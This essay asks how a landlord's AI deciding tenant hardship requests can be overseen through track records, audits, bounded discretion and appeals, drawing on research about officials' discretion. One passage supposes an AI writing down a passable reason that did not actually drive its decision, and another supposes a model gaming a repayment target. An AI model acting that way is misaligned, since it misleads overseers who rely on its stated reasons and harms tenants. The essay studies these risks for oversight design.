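# Overseeing AI moral judgment without following every step: track records, audits, bounded discretion, standards and appeals

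## What lies between checking every step and leaving the AI to decide?

AI systems now take part in many decisions with moral content. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) gives the examples of predicting whether an offender will reoffend, choosing a patient's treatment and carrying out a military defence plan within its original orders. A person or institution remains answerable for such decisions but often cannot follow how the AI reached each one. There may be too many decisions, or the reasoning may not divide into steps that a person could check. The overseer then needs another basis for judging whether to trust the decisions.

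A hypothetical housing association, a non-profit landlord, lets tenants ask for more time when they fall behind with the rent. An AI decides 10,000 of these hardship requests a year. It reads the tenant's form, the payment ledger and any letter or call transcript sent with the request, then grants extra time, proposes a repayment plan or refuses. The staff can read 300 cases closely in a year, or 3 percent.

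Two tenants might fill in the same form identically. Both are six weeks behind, both have ticked "loss of income", and both ask for eight weeks' grace and offer to repay £40 a week after that. One works in a school kitchen, goes unpaid every August and will be paid again in September. The other completed her last repayment plan without missing a week, which makes her look reliable, but she mentions near the end of her letter that she borrowed from a doorstep lender to do it. Eight weeks' grace is enough for the kitchen worker. The danger for the other tenant is that she will borrow again to pay the £40, so a good decision would probably be a smaller instalment and an introduction to a debt adviser, neither of which she asked for. The form has no box for the fact that separates the two cases. Adding one for doorstep loans would not help much, because next month the deciding fact will be something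 else, such as that a tenant needs ten weeks but was too embarrassed to ask for more than two.

*Moral discretion* is the freedom to decide a moral case by weighing its particulars oneself. The association grants the AI this freedom when it lets the AI work out what the loan means for that tenant. The association hopes to get *local judgment* in return, which means that a decision responds to particulars of the case that nobody wrote down in advance. Discretion does not guarantee local judgment, because an AI with complete freedom could still treat every letter that mentions a lender alike.

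The *overseer* is the person or body answerable for the AI's decisions and able to correct, restrict or withdraw it, in this case the association's management. An overseer wants *assurance*, meaning justified confidence that wrong decisions are rarer or milder than a stated limit. Stating a limit makes the claim testable. "No more than one refusal in fifty is indefensible" could turn out to be false, but "the AI is generally fair" gives no assurance because it is hard to say what would count against it. One route to assurance is *stepwise legibility*, which means that an overseer can follow and check each step of the reasoning behind a decision.

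### What checkable reasons leave out

Vijayaraghavan and Badea rank degrees of insight into a moral AI loosely by how hard they are to build. The lowest is a black box, followed by a black box with explanations added afterwards by a second model, and then a formal understanding of how the system learns. The highest is an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision, which comes close to letting people follow every step. They treat the need for such insight as a matter of degree and concede that their recommendations rest on limited evidence.

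Checking every step lets a manager who disagrees with a decision find the faulty step and correct it. But staff who can read 300 cases cannot check the steps in 10,000, and if a second AI checks the rest, the overseer has to trust that AI. A less obvious problem is that demanding checkable reasons can change the decisions themselves. The best-known argument about this comes from the study of states.

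In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examined how governments made land, forests and people "legible", or easy to count and manage from a central office. His model is the scientific forestry that officials developed in Prussia and Saxony from about 1765. Foresters who wanted a constant yield of timber sorted trees into five size classes and calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree of each class. Later they planted forests to suit the calculation, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. According to Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the new forests gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century. Then growth fell steeply. The foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and mixed vegetation that built up the soil, which their tables left out.

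Scott's *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* uses the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge that comes only from experience. It applies to situations that are broadly similar but never identical, and Scott says nobody can reduce it to principles that a novice could learn from a book. People who have it often cannot explain it. He repeats a story from medical training about a physician, around 1900, who was remarkably good at diagnosing early syphilis but did not know how he did it. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for weeks before all three realised that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eye. He argues that every formal scheme depends on such knowledge, so a scheme that suppresses it undermines itself. Because of this dependence, workers can bring production almost to a halt just by following all the rules to the letter.

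Requiring an AI to give only reasons its overseer can check can do similar damage. Suppose the association accepts a decision only if each step cites a box on the form, an entry in the ledger or a clause of its policy. Staff can confirm "six weeks behind" and "last plan completed" this way, but not that one sentence in a letter reverses the meaning of the completed plan. The AI can comply by ignoring the sentence and giving both tenants the same eight weeks. It can also act on the sentence but write down another reason that will pass, so that staff check a reason that did not produce the decision. If the association then selects or trains its AI by how well its reasons pass, it will reinforce one habit or the other.

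Tenants would adapt too. Their advisers would presumably learn within a few months which phrases earn an extension. When France taxed houses by their doors and windows, peasants adapted by building with as few openings as possible, which Scott says harmed rural health for more than a century.

However, Scott's argument applies only in part. He says he is not making a blanket case against planning, and the catastrophes in his book required not only legibility but also overconfidence in rational design, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. He considers administrative simplification itself an ordinary tool on which welfare and freedom depend. For example, people in several Connecticut towns call their road to Durham the "Durham Road". This works well for them, but a dispatcher sending an ambulance to an injured motorist on one of those roads needs to know it as Route 77.

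A language model also learns differently from an experienced practitioner. Metis grows from long practice in one setting, where people face the consequences of their own mistakes. A language model has learned about hardship largely from text and has never been in a tenant's home. It may well respond to the line about the lender, but that is not Scott's local knowledge, and the reasons for trusting local knowledge do not automatically apply to it. Even the physician's colleagues had evidence for his diagnoses, because laboratory tests confirmed them before anybody could explain them, whereas no laboratory test can show whether a refusal was fair.

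### The same mistake in every copy

Leaving the AI to decide alone avoids the damage that checking does, but the overseer then has no way to find out when the AI is wrong. Scott describes an outsider in a community he cannot understand, who must rely on a local guide and is therefore open to manipulation. The association could be in trouble even if the AI is not manipulative, because an honest AI can also be mistaken.

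Scale makes this worse than it would be with human staff. Suppose the AI misreads a type of request that makes up 2 percent of the total. If twenty housing officers decided 500 requests each, one officer with that blind spot would mishandle about ten cases a year, and colleagues who decided similar requests differently would eventually expose the pattern. An AI deciding all 10,000 requests would mishandle 200. Its refusals in those cases would be as fluent and assured as in any others, and no colleague's decisions would contradict them. Every other landlord using the same model may have the same fault. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, makes the general point that goals developers build into a model's character operate in a correlated way across all its instances. One benefit he sees in having AIs with different values is that their failures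 would not all happen together.

Good behaviour in testing is only partial evidence of how a system will behave in new situations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes. Vijayaraghavan and Badea discuss a proposed "Moral Turing Test", on which two systems with the same inputs and outputs have the same moral status. They object that a machine that had memorised enough examples would pass, with no guarantee of how it would behave in other cases. They do think people can trust a black-box moral agent if its makers combine a built-in moral framework with learning from experience. But that is advice for building a system, and a landlord who has bought a finished one still has to find out how it treats tenants.

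### How much moral autonomy developers want

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers who have written most openly about this, lean toward different answers. Each publishes a *model specification*, a document saying how its AI models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its model Claude a constitution.

In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, even in cases where some people would dislike the result. The chain ranks instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on its models and from users. OpenAI's reason is partly political. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of the social good, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. It also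 doesn't expect greater intelligence to remove the need for guidance, because intelligence alone does not determine how to weigh one value against another.

Anthropic aims more at character and judgment. Joe Carlsmith, who works there and helped write Claude's constitution, explained the approach at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself and not for the company. He distinguishes a constitution that works as law, where the model keeps checking what the document requires, from one that works as character, where the model has absorbed the values and acts on them directly. Anthropic currently builds Claude in the second way. In an argument for judgment close to Scott's, Carlsmith says that turning moral common sense into a system of rules usually loses much of it, and a model that faithfully follows the rules then does worse than it would have done using its own judgment. He adds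 that a mind loyal only to a document would stay loyal if someone rewrote the document to require atrocities.

The case depends on his claim that current models already understand moral common sense very well, but he offers no measurements of this in the talk. He acknowledges that the evidence behind such design choices is scanty and often not public, and he considers the choice between law and character undecided. He also grants that readers often can't tell from the constitution's text what Claude will do.

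The companies differ less than these descriptions suggest. OpenAI accepts that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters, and expects trust to depend increasingly on dispositions such as respecting the scope of one's autonomy. Claude has a few absolute prohibitions, and its highest priority is to avoid undermining legitimate human oversight. Carlsmith explains that it may refuse work on grounds of conscience but may not resist when Anthropic decides to shut it down. If the housing association set a maximum of eight weeks, either kind of model would probably keep to it, and any difference between them would appear in cases the policy doesn't cover.

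Neither attitude gives the association assurance about its own 10,000 decisions. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, such documents mostly shape a model's character rather than police its individual outputs, and no independent body settles disputes over what they mean. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that broad language gives authority to whoever applies it, which in the association's office is the AI.

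### Five designs

An overseer who rejects both extremes has five main designs to choose from, and can combine them.

The association can judge the AI by its *track record*, the scored results of its past decisions, which serve as evidence about its future ones. For example, it might count how many tenants who received extra time had cleared their debt a year later. It can also carry out a *sampled audit*, a close review of some of the AI's decisions, chosen at random or by risk. The sample would be the 300 cases that staff have time to review. Finally, it can confine the AI to a *zone of discretion*, the set of decisions the AI may make without permission. The AI might be allowed to grant any extension of up to eight weeks, but would have to refer any refusal likely to end in eviction to a person.

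The association can also choose whether to give the AI rules or standards. The content of a *rule*, such as a numerical limit, is fixed before a case arises. A *standard*, such as "act reasonably", gets its content when someone applies it, so standards leave the AI room to respond to the letter about the lender. The association can also allow an *appeal*, a request that someone with authority reconsider a particular decision. The person who hears it may decide the case afresh or practise *deferential review*, upholding the decision unless it is clearly unreasonable, even if she would have decided otherwise.

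Each design should be judged by how much local judgment it preserves and how much assurance it gives. The case of the tenant with the loan shows how easily a design can miss a mistake. Suppose the AI overlooks the line in her letter and grants exactly what she asked for. A random audit of 300 cases has a 3 percent chance of including hers. Her case will count as a success in the track record if she borrows again to keep up the payments. The decision is within the limits of the AI's discretion, and she is unlikely to appeal because the AI granted her request.

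## What happens when human officials get more discretion, or more monitoring?

The case for giving up step-by-step checks depends on how much local judgment adds. If it adds little, the housing association could write a detailed policy and have the AI apply it. Governments have faced the same choice with their own staff for much longer, and researchers have measured what happened to pollution, prices and public projects when officials had more or less freedom. Few of those officials' decisions are as morally loaded as a hardship request, but the research tests the main reason for allowing discretion, the claim that people close to a case know useful things that nobody can put on a form.

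### Choosing which factories to inspect

The pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, sends inspectors to factories to sample air and water. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the regulator on 960 plants, beginning in August 2009. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for half the plants, but it had to assign the extra visits at random. For the other 480, it kept choosing which plants to visit.

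Doubling the inspections increased compliance only slightly. The added visits were random and found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose, and the researchers concluded that this poor targeting explained the weak effect. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it focused heavily on those it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten visits a year, while half the plants got less than one.

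To estimate the value of letting the regulator choose which plants to inspect, the researchers built a model in which the regulator sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities, then simulated assigning the same number of inspections by lottery. Inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as those assigned by lottery. That figure depends on the model being right. The experiment itself showed only that extra random visits had little effect and turned up fewer of the worst offenders.

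Head office does not seem to have ignored the reports from the extra visits. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that the officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in which group, and it found no sign that they treated the groups differently. They seldom acted against plants in either group. At any given point in their dealings with a comparison plant, they took no action about 83 percent of the time. Even a reading more than five times the legal limit made inaction only 12 to 18 percentage points less likely, depending on the statistical model. A random visit that found a mild violation would therefore seldom have led to any action.

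Officials also used judgment when they did pursue a plant. In one file, the regulator ordered a plant to close in January 2009. The plant installed new equipment, but after two more inspections the regulator ordered it to close again in May. The regulator lifted that order in June, once the plant had changed its production process.

Discretion helped in Gujarat because the regulator had some idea which plants were dirty and could concentrate its visits on them. But Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Their findings support both letting officials choose where to look and giving them better instruments. The findings are more relevant to how the association's staff should pick the 300 cases they read than to how the AI should decide them.

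### Buying supplies and finishing projects

Procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, buy everyday supplies for public offices, such as paper and printer toner, and a separate government accounting office has to approve the spending. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran an experiment with 600 of these officers in 26 districts. One group got more autonomy. They could spend more cash without prior approval, and the accounting office could demand only the documents on a fixed list. A second group could earn a bonus for getting good value, a third had both the autonomy and the chance of a bonus, and a comparison group had neither.

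Autonomy alone cut prices by 9 percent without reducing quality, while the bonus alone had little effect. Both results depended on the accounting office that did the monitoring. Autonomy saved the most where that office tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonus worked only where such delays were uncommon, presumably because officers cannot earn a reward for a purchase that is still awaiting approval.

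So the Punjab officers used their freedom well mainly where the people checking them were themselves causing problems. The goods were also standard, which let the researchers compare the prices different offices paid for similar items. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, the researchers caution that more freedom might in time attract dishonest people to the job, although giving monitors less power might attract better people to monitoring. They suggest combining autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase, which means the overseer still has to check, but later.

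Research on Nigeria's civil service found a similar pattern, but it was observational, so autonomy and monitoring were not assigned at random. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combined independent engineers' assessments of how complete 4,700 public projects were with a survey of management in the 63 organisations responsible. Project completion rates were 18 percent higher where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between organisations), and 14 percent lower where organisations relied one standard deviation more on incentives and monitoring.

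Causation could also run the other way, since superiors may trust a ministry that finishes its projects with more discretion and send inspectors to one that fails. Rasul and Rogger explain the harm from monitoring by saying that officials juggle many tasks and the incentives were badly targeted. If they are right, autonomy looks good in Nigeria partly because the monitoring was poor.

*Management, organizational performance, and task clarity* (Rasul et al., 2020), a later study of Ghana, surveyed civil servants in 45 organisations and examined records of more than 3,600 tasks. It was also observational and found the same overall pattern as in Nigeria, but it gives more detail on how the pattern varied with the type of task. The link between monitoring and unfinished work was weaker for tasks whose content was clear at the outset. The link between autonomy and finished work was stronger for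 tasks where people could tell afterwards whether the job was done.

Nobody can specify in advance what a good answer to a hardship request like that of the tenant with the doorstep loan would look like, so tight monitoring would probably do damage. It is also hard to tell a year later whether the answer was right, and in Ghana autonomy was less strongly correlated with results when work was hard to judge afterwards. The finding therefore doesn't support a simple policy of more discretion or more monitoring for the association. It does suggest that discretion would be more useful if the association found a better way to recognise a good decision afterwards.

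### Aid workers and their targets

Foreign aid has the same difficulty, because much of what aid agencies try to achieve is hard to count. In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), the political scientist Dan Honig compared agencies that let field staff steer projects with agencies that controlled projects from headquarters. He built a database of more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies in 180 countries over 40 years, and added eight case studies (Honig 2019, *The Power of Letting Go*).

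As a country became more fragile and unpredictable, agencies that gave field staff more control kept their performance fairly steady, while other agencies were less able to. The benefit of field control also depended on the kind of work. Honig found no clear advantage in building roads, but he did find one in improving how a government manages its transport. Headquarters can measure road building from a distance by counting kilometres, but it has no comparable measure of whether a ministry is better run.

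Two projects to improve local government in South Africa in the mid-2000s illustrate the difference. The American agency, USAID, sent trainers to give sessions on set topics such as debt management and counted how many people attended. It met its targets, but municipalities were not interested and little changed. One municipal manager whose office had received both training and an adviser could not remember USAID being there. The British agency, DFID, placed advisers in municipalities for long periods, let them set their own goals and had them report on their own performance. DFID did not achieve everything it wanted, but municipal practices shifted somewhat, and the South African government used the project as a model for its own.

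Honig attributes such results to "soft information", meaning things a skilled observer can act on but cannot prove to anyone else. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2019), which analyses more than 9,000 projects, he gives the hypothetical example of a training programme run with a country's youth minister. An aid worker senses that the minister is about to lose his job and that his successor will drop anything associated with him, so she starts bringing career civil servants onto the programme's committee. Her reasons are good, but she could not document them for headquarters.

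In Honig's account, tight control does damage in two ways. Staff aim at the indicator, which then stops being a good sign of success. They also stop finding things out, because there is little point in learning what they can't act on. Honig connects this with Scott's argument about metis and legibility, and suggests that less predictable places are also harder to understand from a distance. He finds that agencies whose funders and legislatures keep them politically insecure control their staff more tightly, even where this makes the projects worse.

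The evidence has weaknesses. USAID and DFID differ in many ways besides how much freedom they give their staff, and Honig took some agencies' results from their own completion reports. Comparing each agency's performance in stable and unstable countries helps, since an agency that rates itself generously presumably does so everywhere, but it doesn't rule out that agencies with freer staff also have better staff. Honig doesn't recommend maximum freedom. "It's horses for courses," he told an audience in Brussels, according to the development news site Devex. He favours targets and payment by results for delivering vaccines and building roads.

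Where targets don't fit, he still wants staff to answer for what they do by explaining it. He cites Ruth Levine, a programme director at the Hewlett Foundation, who questions new grant-makers on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether she would have made the same choice. This takes trust and time. Levine can do it because her team is small, but the association could not have such a conversation about 10,000 tenants.

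### All or nothing in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what strict application of a rule can do to a person who badly needs an exception, which none of these studies shows. The tax administration paid parents an advance toward the cost of childcare, and parents paid the rest. If a parent could not show that she had paid all of her share, the administration reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. A gap of a few hundred euros could leave a family owing more than ten thousand.

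The administration also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them the payment plans that other debtors could get. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some lost their homes. A committee of the Dutch parliament concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament for passing legislation too rigid to do justice to individual situations, and criticised ministers, the tax administration and the administrative courts, which had upheld the strict reading for years. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

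In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, abandoned its earlier reading of the law and held that the administration could reclaim a proportionate amount. Officials had therefore had some discretion all along, but they and the judges had read the law as giving them none. An overseer who wants an AI to make exceptions would be unwise to rely on a clause that merely permits them.

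Too little discretion was only part of the problem in the scandal. The tax administration had a good deal of latitude over whom to suspect, while a parent under suspicion could hardly get anyone to consider her circumstances. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the administration had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, both as one of the indicators in the software that selected applications for checking and in staff searches for organised fraud. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), looked more widely at Dutch policy against benefit fraud. It found that parliament, government and courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

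### Bias, favouritism and inconsistency

There is also good evidence for restricting discretion. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared the decisions of American immigration judges. In the Miami court, a Colombian asylum seeker had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. Differences between the applicants can hardly explain such a large gap. Worries about similar gaps between judges in criminal courts led the United States to adopt sentencing guidelines.

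Honig lists several drawbacks of freeing staff from control. They may pursue private benefits or their own plans, and well-meaning staff may be wrong. Discretion also makes it easier for staff to act on prejudice. In policing, he says, relying on officers' judgment clearly leads to unequal treatment by race, though it is unclear whether tight control of officers gives better results. Some work is also like baking a cake, where any departure from a precise recipe is likely to make things worse.

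The four studies of discretion provide little evidence about these drawbacks, because their main results are averages. Officers in Punjab could have paid 9 percent less on average even if some of them favoured a friend's shop. A high completion rate in Nigeria doesn't show whether the projects went to the villages that most needed them. This matters a great deal for a landlord, since treating similar tenants alike is part of deciding their requests well. An AI that reduced arrears overall would look like a success by these studies' measures even if it was consistently harsher with tenants who write poor English.

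The settings also limit how far these findings apply. The governments of Gujarat, Punjab, Nigeria and Ghana have limited resources, and in Punjab the monitors were themselves causing delays. A well-run inspectorate might do less harm, so removing it might bring smaller gains. The studies make a fairly strong case that local judgment can be very valuable where staff have information their superiors lack and where checking is slow or aimed at the wrong thing, but they don't establish that more discretion is better in general.

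### Replacing the official with an AI

An AI might remove some of the inconsistency that *Refugee Roulette* found. If the association uses one model with one set of instructions, a tenant's chances should depend less on who opens the letter. But all copies of the model will miss the same things.

Differences between officials are also useful in a way that averages don't show. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public services depend on staff with a variety of moral outlooks. Lenient and strict colleagues correct one another, and some question instructions or blow the whistle. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the Dutch tax administration, wrote a memo saying that it had acted reprehensibly toward a group of parents and ought to compensate them. Her superiors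 didn't act on it, so having staff with varied outlooks doesn't guarantee that mistakes are corrected. But if one model handled every file, such a memo might never be written.

Schmitz and Bryson warn that widespread use of AI could reduce this variety and weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist extreme policies. They cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's view that AI systems resemble the "indifferent" type of official in Zacka's account. They think even this may be optimistic, because a system could favour the company that supplies it. Their argument is theoretical, and they have not measured how much variety an office loses when it adopts AI. An association could presumably keep some variety by running models from different developers or retaining a few human officers.

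Human officials and AIs also have different motives. Officials accept limits on their freedom in exchange for security and a predictable career, and Schmitz and Bryson argue that holding them accountable depends on their responding to penalties. An AI has no career, so it neither fears dismissal nor hopes for promotion. Some familiar reasons for distrusting discretion therefore don't apply to the association's AI, because it has no relatives who need a flat, no use for a bribe, and no holidays to delay a difficult file. However, while the association can withdraw or retrain the AI after a bad decision, it cannot expect the prospect of dismissal to make the AI more careful, as it might with an employee.

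That makes choosing the right decision-maker more important. Honig draws on the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between accountability through sanctions and accountability through selection, which means finding people whose judgment and motives one can trust. For an AI, selection includes training, which may bring back the problem with targets. Even without ambition or fear, a model that a developer or landlord trains to score well on repayment rates may learn to grant time to tenants who would have paid anyway, much as USAID's trainers filled seats.

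The main reason to doubt that these results apply to AI is that the gains came largely from officials' first-hand knowledge. DFID's advisers lived in the municipalities they advised, Gujarat's inspectors had been inside the plants, and procurement officers in Punjab could learn which local shops were cheap and reliable. The association's AI has only the tenant's file. Suppose a tenant with a bad hip lost her cleaning job because the lift in her building has been broken for a month. A housing officer who has visited the building may know about the lift, but the AI will have that information only if someone has written it down.

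An AI has some advantages over human officials. Honig's field staff stopped gathering information when they could not use it, but an AI can read a long letter to the end with almost no effort. It could also compare far more files than any officer sees, and might notice that the same doorstep lender appears in forty of them. We can't tell from studies of human officials whether this makes up for never having been there in person.

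The association could test this itself with an experiment like the one in Punjab. The AI would apply a detailed written policy to a random half of the requests and be free to weigh the whole letter in the other half. Bandiera and her colleagues could compare their groups by the price each paid for the same goods, but the association would first have to decide what counts as a good result for a tenant and how long to wait for it.

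## Can a record of good outcomes stand in for reasons?

The association could judge the AI by its track record, looking at what happened to the tenants and ignoring how the AI reasons. This preserves most of the AI's local judgment, because it can still respond to whatever it finds in a letter. How much assurance the record gives depends on how many results the association can score, how accurately it can score them, and whether next year's requests resemble last year's.

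### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a well-known case for trusting results. Critics were urging doctors to use simpler AI models that they could explain, even if these were less accurate. London replied that this demand suits structural engineering, because engineers know nearly everything that determines whether a bridge will stand, but doctors know much less about why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and nobody is sure yet why lithium steadies mood. An experienced doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses also relies on associations she could not fully explain.

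Convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers hoped that high doses of beta-carotene and retinol would protect against lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because people taking the supplements were getting the disease and dying at higher rates than those who weren't. London concludes that people should put careful testing of results ahead of explanations where they understand causes poorly.

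In return, London wants regulators to confine each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with normal care in trials, and keep checking it as conditions change. One of his examples shows why the limits matter. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating matched the data, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would have wrongly given those patients low priority. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a more transparent model that they could correct by hand. London thinks the remedy is to work out which question the data can be used to answer and use the model only for that.

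The association's ledger could mislead in the same way. Suppose tenants with severe depression nearly always clear their arrears because the association sends each of them a support worker. An AI trained on the ledger might conclude that these tenants need no special help.

London's comparison with doctors also raises the question of whether people demand more transparency from AI than from one another. A housing officer can give reasons for a refusal, but she may have thought of them afterwards, and few landlords would investigate. One reply is that doctors may avoid or misuse a system they can't interpret, so that its accuracy never benefits patients. Another, from Lange (2025) in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is that human experts give signs when they are going wrong, such as hesitating or departing from the accepted methods of their field, whereas an AI's mistakes usually look like its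 correct answers.

A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations. The association's AI belongs to the more worrying group, since its decisions reach the tenant without going through an officer. London's argument still helps the association, because it shows that people can reasonably trust a decision-maker that can't explain itself if they have good evidence of its results. Medicine gets that evidence from trials whose outcomes doctors can measure.

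### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an AI has the same probability *p* of making a bad decision each time, and each decision is independent of the others. The probability that *n* decisions in a row are all good is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

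*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, if there are no failures in *n* independent cases, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A run of 3,000 clean decisions therefore supports an upper limit of about 0.1 percent on the failure rate, or ten bad decisions a year among the association's 10,000. The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1 percent, a clean run of 3,000 would happen less than one time in twenty.

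The association can claim that no more than one refusal in fifty is indefensible after only 150 refusals in a row that it can defend. Halving that limit doubles the number of cases needed. A single bad decision among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16 percent, and the association would then need about 4,700 decisions in total, with no further failures, to get back to 0.1 percent.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that a landlord could easily get wrong. If an advice centre sends requests in batches of ten nearly identical letters, the AI will probably get each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. In that case 3,000 letters count as only 300 independent cases, and the limit is 1 percent.

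The scoring also has to be correct. If the scorer misses half of all bad decisions, a clean record of 3,000 decisions supports an upper limit of 0.2 percent on the rate of bad ones. If she misses nine in ten, the limit is 1 percent. A scorer who looked only at repayment would never notice the mistake about the doorstep loan, so her record would support no limit on the rate of mistakes of that kind.

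Future requests also have to resemble past ones. If a large local employer closed, the association might receive hundreds of letters unlike any it had seen. Even if the requests stay the same, the limit is an average over all of them. A type of request that makes up 2 percent of the total supplies about 60 of the 3,000 cases, and 60 clean decisions can't support a limit lower than 5 percent for the tenants who make it.

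Finally, the model must stay the same, and suppliers update their models often. Suppose the association scores 1,000 clean decisions under each of three successive versions. It can claim 0.1 percent only if it assumes that all three are equally reliable. The current version's own 1,000 decisions support only 0.3 percent, and the next version will start with no record. Slow results make this worse. If it takes a year to find out whether a tenant has cleared her debt and the supplier updates the model every four months, every result will be about a model the association no longer uses. Rewriting the AI's instructions has much the same effect as changing the model.

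The association could ask its supplier to keep one version running for longer. It could also test the new version on the old 3,000 requests before switching. If the two versions agreed on 2,950, staff would need to read only the 50 on which they differed. The earlier results would still be evidence about the decisions that matched, but staff could not learn from the comparison how the new version would handle new kinds of requests.

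Even a sound record doesn't settle what an officer should do when she thinks the AI is wrong about a particular case. Lange discusses an argument, which philosophers first made about human authorities, that if someone is reliably right more often than you, you will make fewer mistakes by adopting their verdict outright than by mixing in your own reasons. Lange rejects this for AI but still makes deference the default. A user should hold back from deferring when a question lies outside the area where people have validated the AI, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or when she has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. An officer who knows that the lift in a tenant's building is broken has a reason of that last kind, however good the AI's record is.

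### 275 million miles

Driverless cars show how long it can take to build a record when the harm is rare. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a report on the calculation. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to go that far. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

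By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Its cars were in about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 95 percent. They were in 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury.

This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on those streets. Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly the distance RAND asked for, but that is still too short for a statistically meaningful result on deaths, so Waymo does not yet compare them separately. The evidence on injuries became convincing sooner because injuries are much more common than deaths and the difference from human drivers was so large. The association could likewise learn faster from missed instalments than from evictions,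 provided that missed instalments predict the harm it cares about.

Waymo tries to make its comparison with human drivers fair. It uses human crash records from the counties where it operates, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts its injury figures for crashes that people never report to the police. Independent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). However, Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) described Austin as an exception, while Waymo's own figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different mileages, so both could be right, but an overseer in Austin would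 want to know why they differ before relying on the national figure.

The assumptions behind the rule of three matter here too. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it was preparing to run driverless cars in Denver, which gets a lot of snow, unlike the cities in the record. It was also testing its system in a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Most of its analysis pools miles from many software releases. Waymo acknowledges this, and it decides whether to approve each new release by testing it against set criteria rather than relying on old crash rates. It then uses results from the road to check whether the approval process is working.

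### Who scores a moral decision?

People can see whether an airbag has inflated without taking any view about ethics, but the association has no such check for whether a refusal was fair. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that this lack of an independent check makes it hard to identify moral experts. Someone who knows no meteorology can test a weather forecaster by comparing her forecasts with the weather, whereas people can test someone's moral judgments only against other moral judgments, usually their own.

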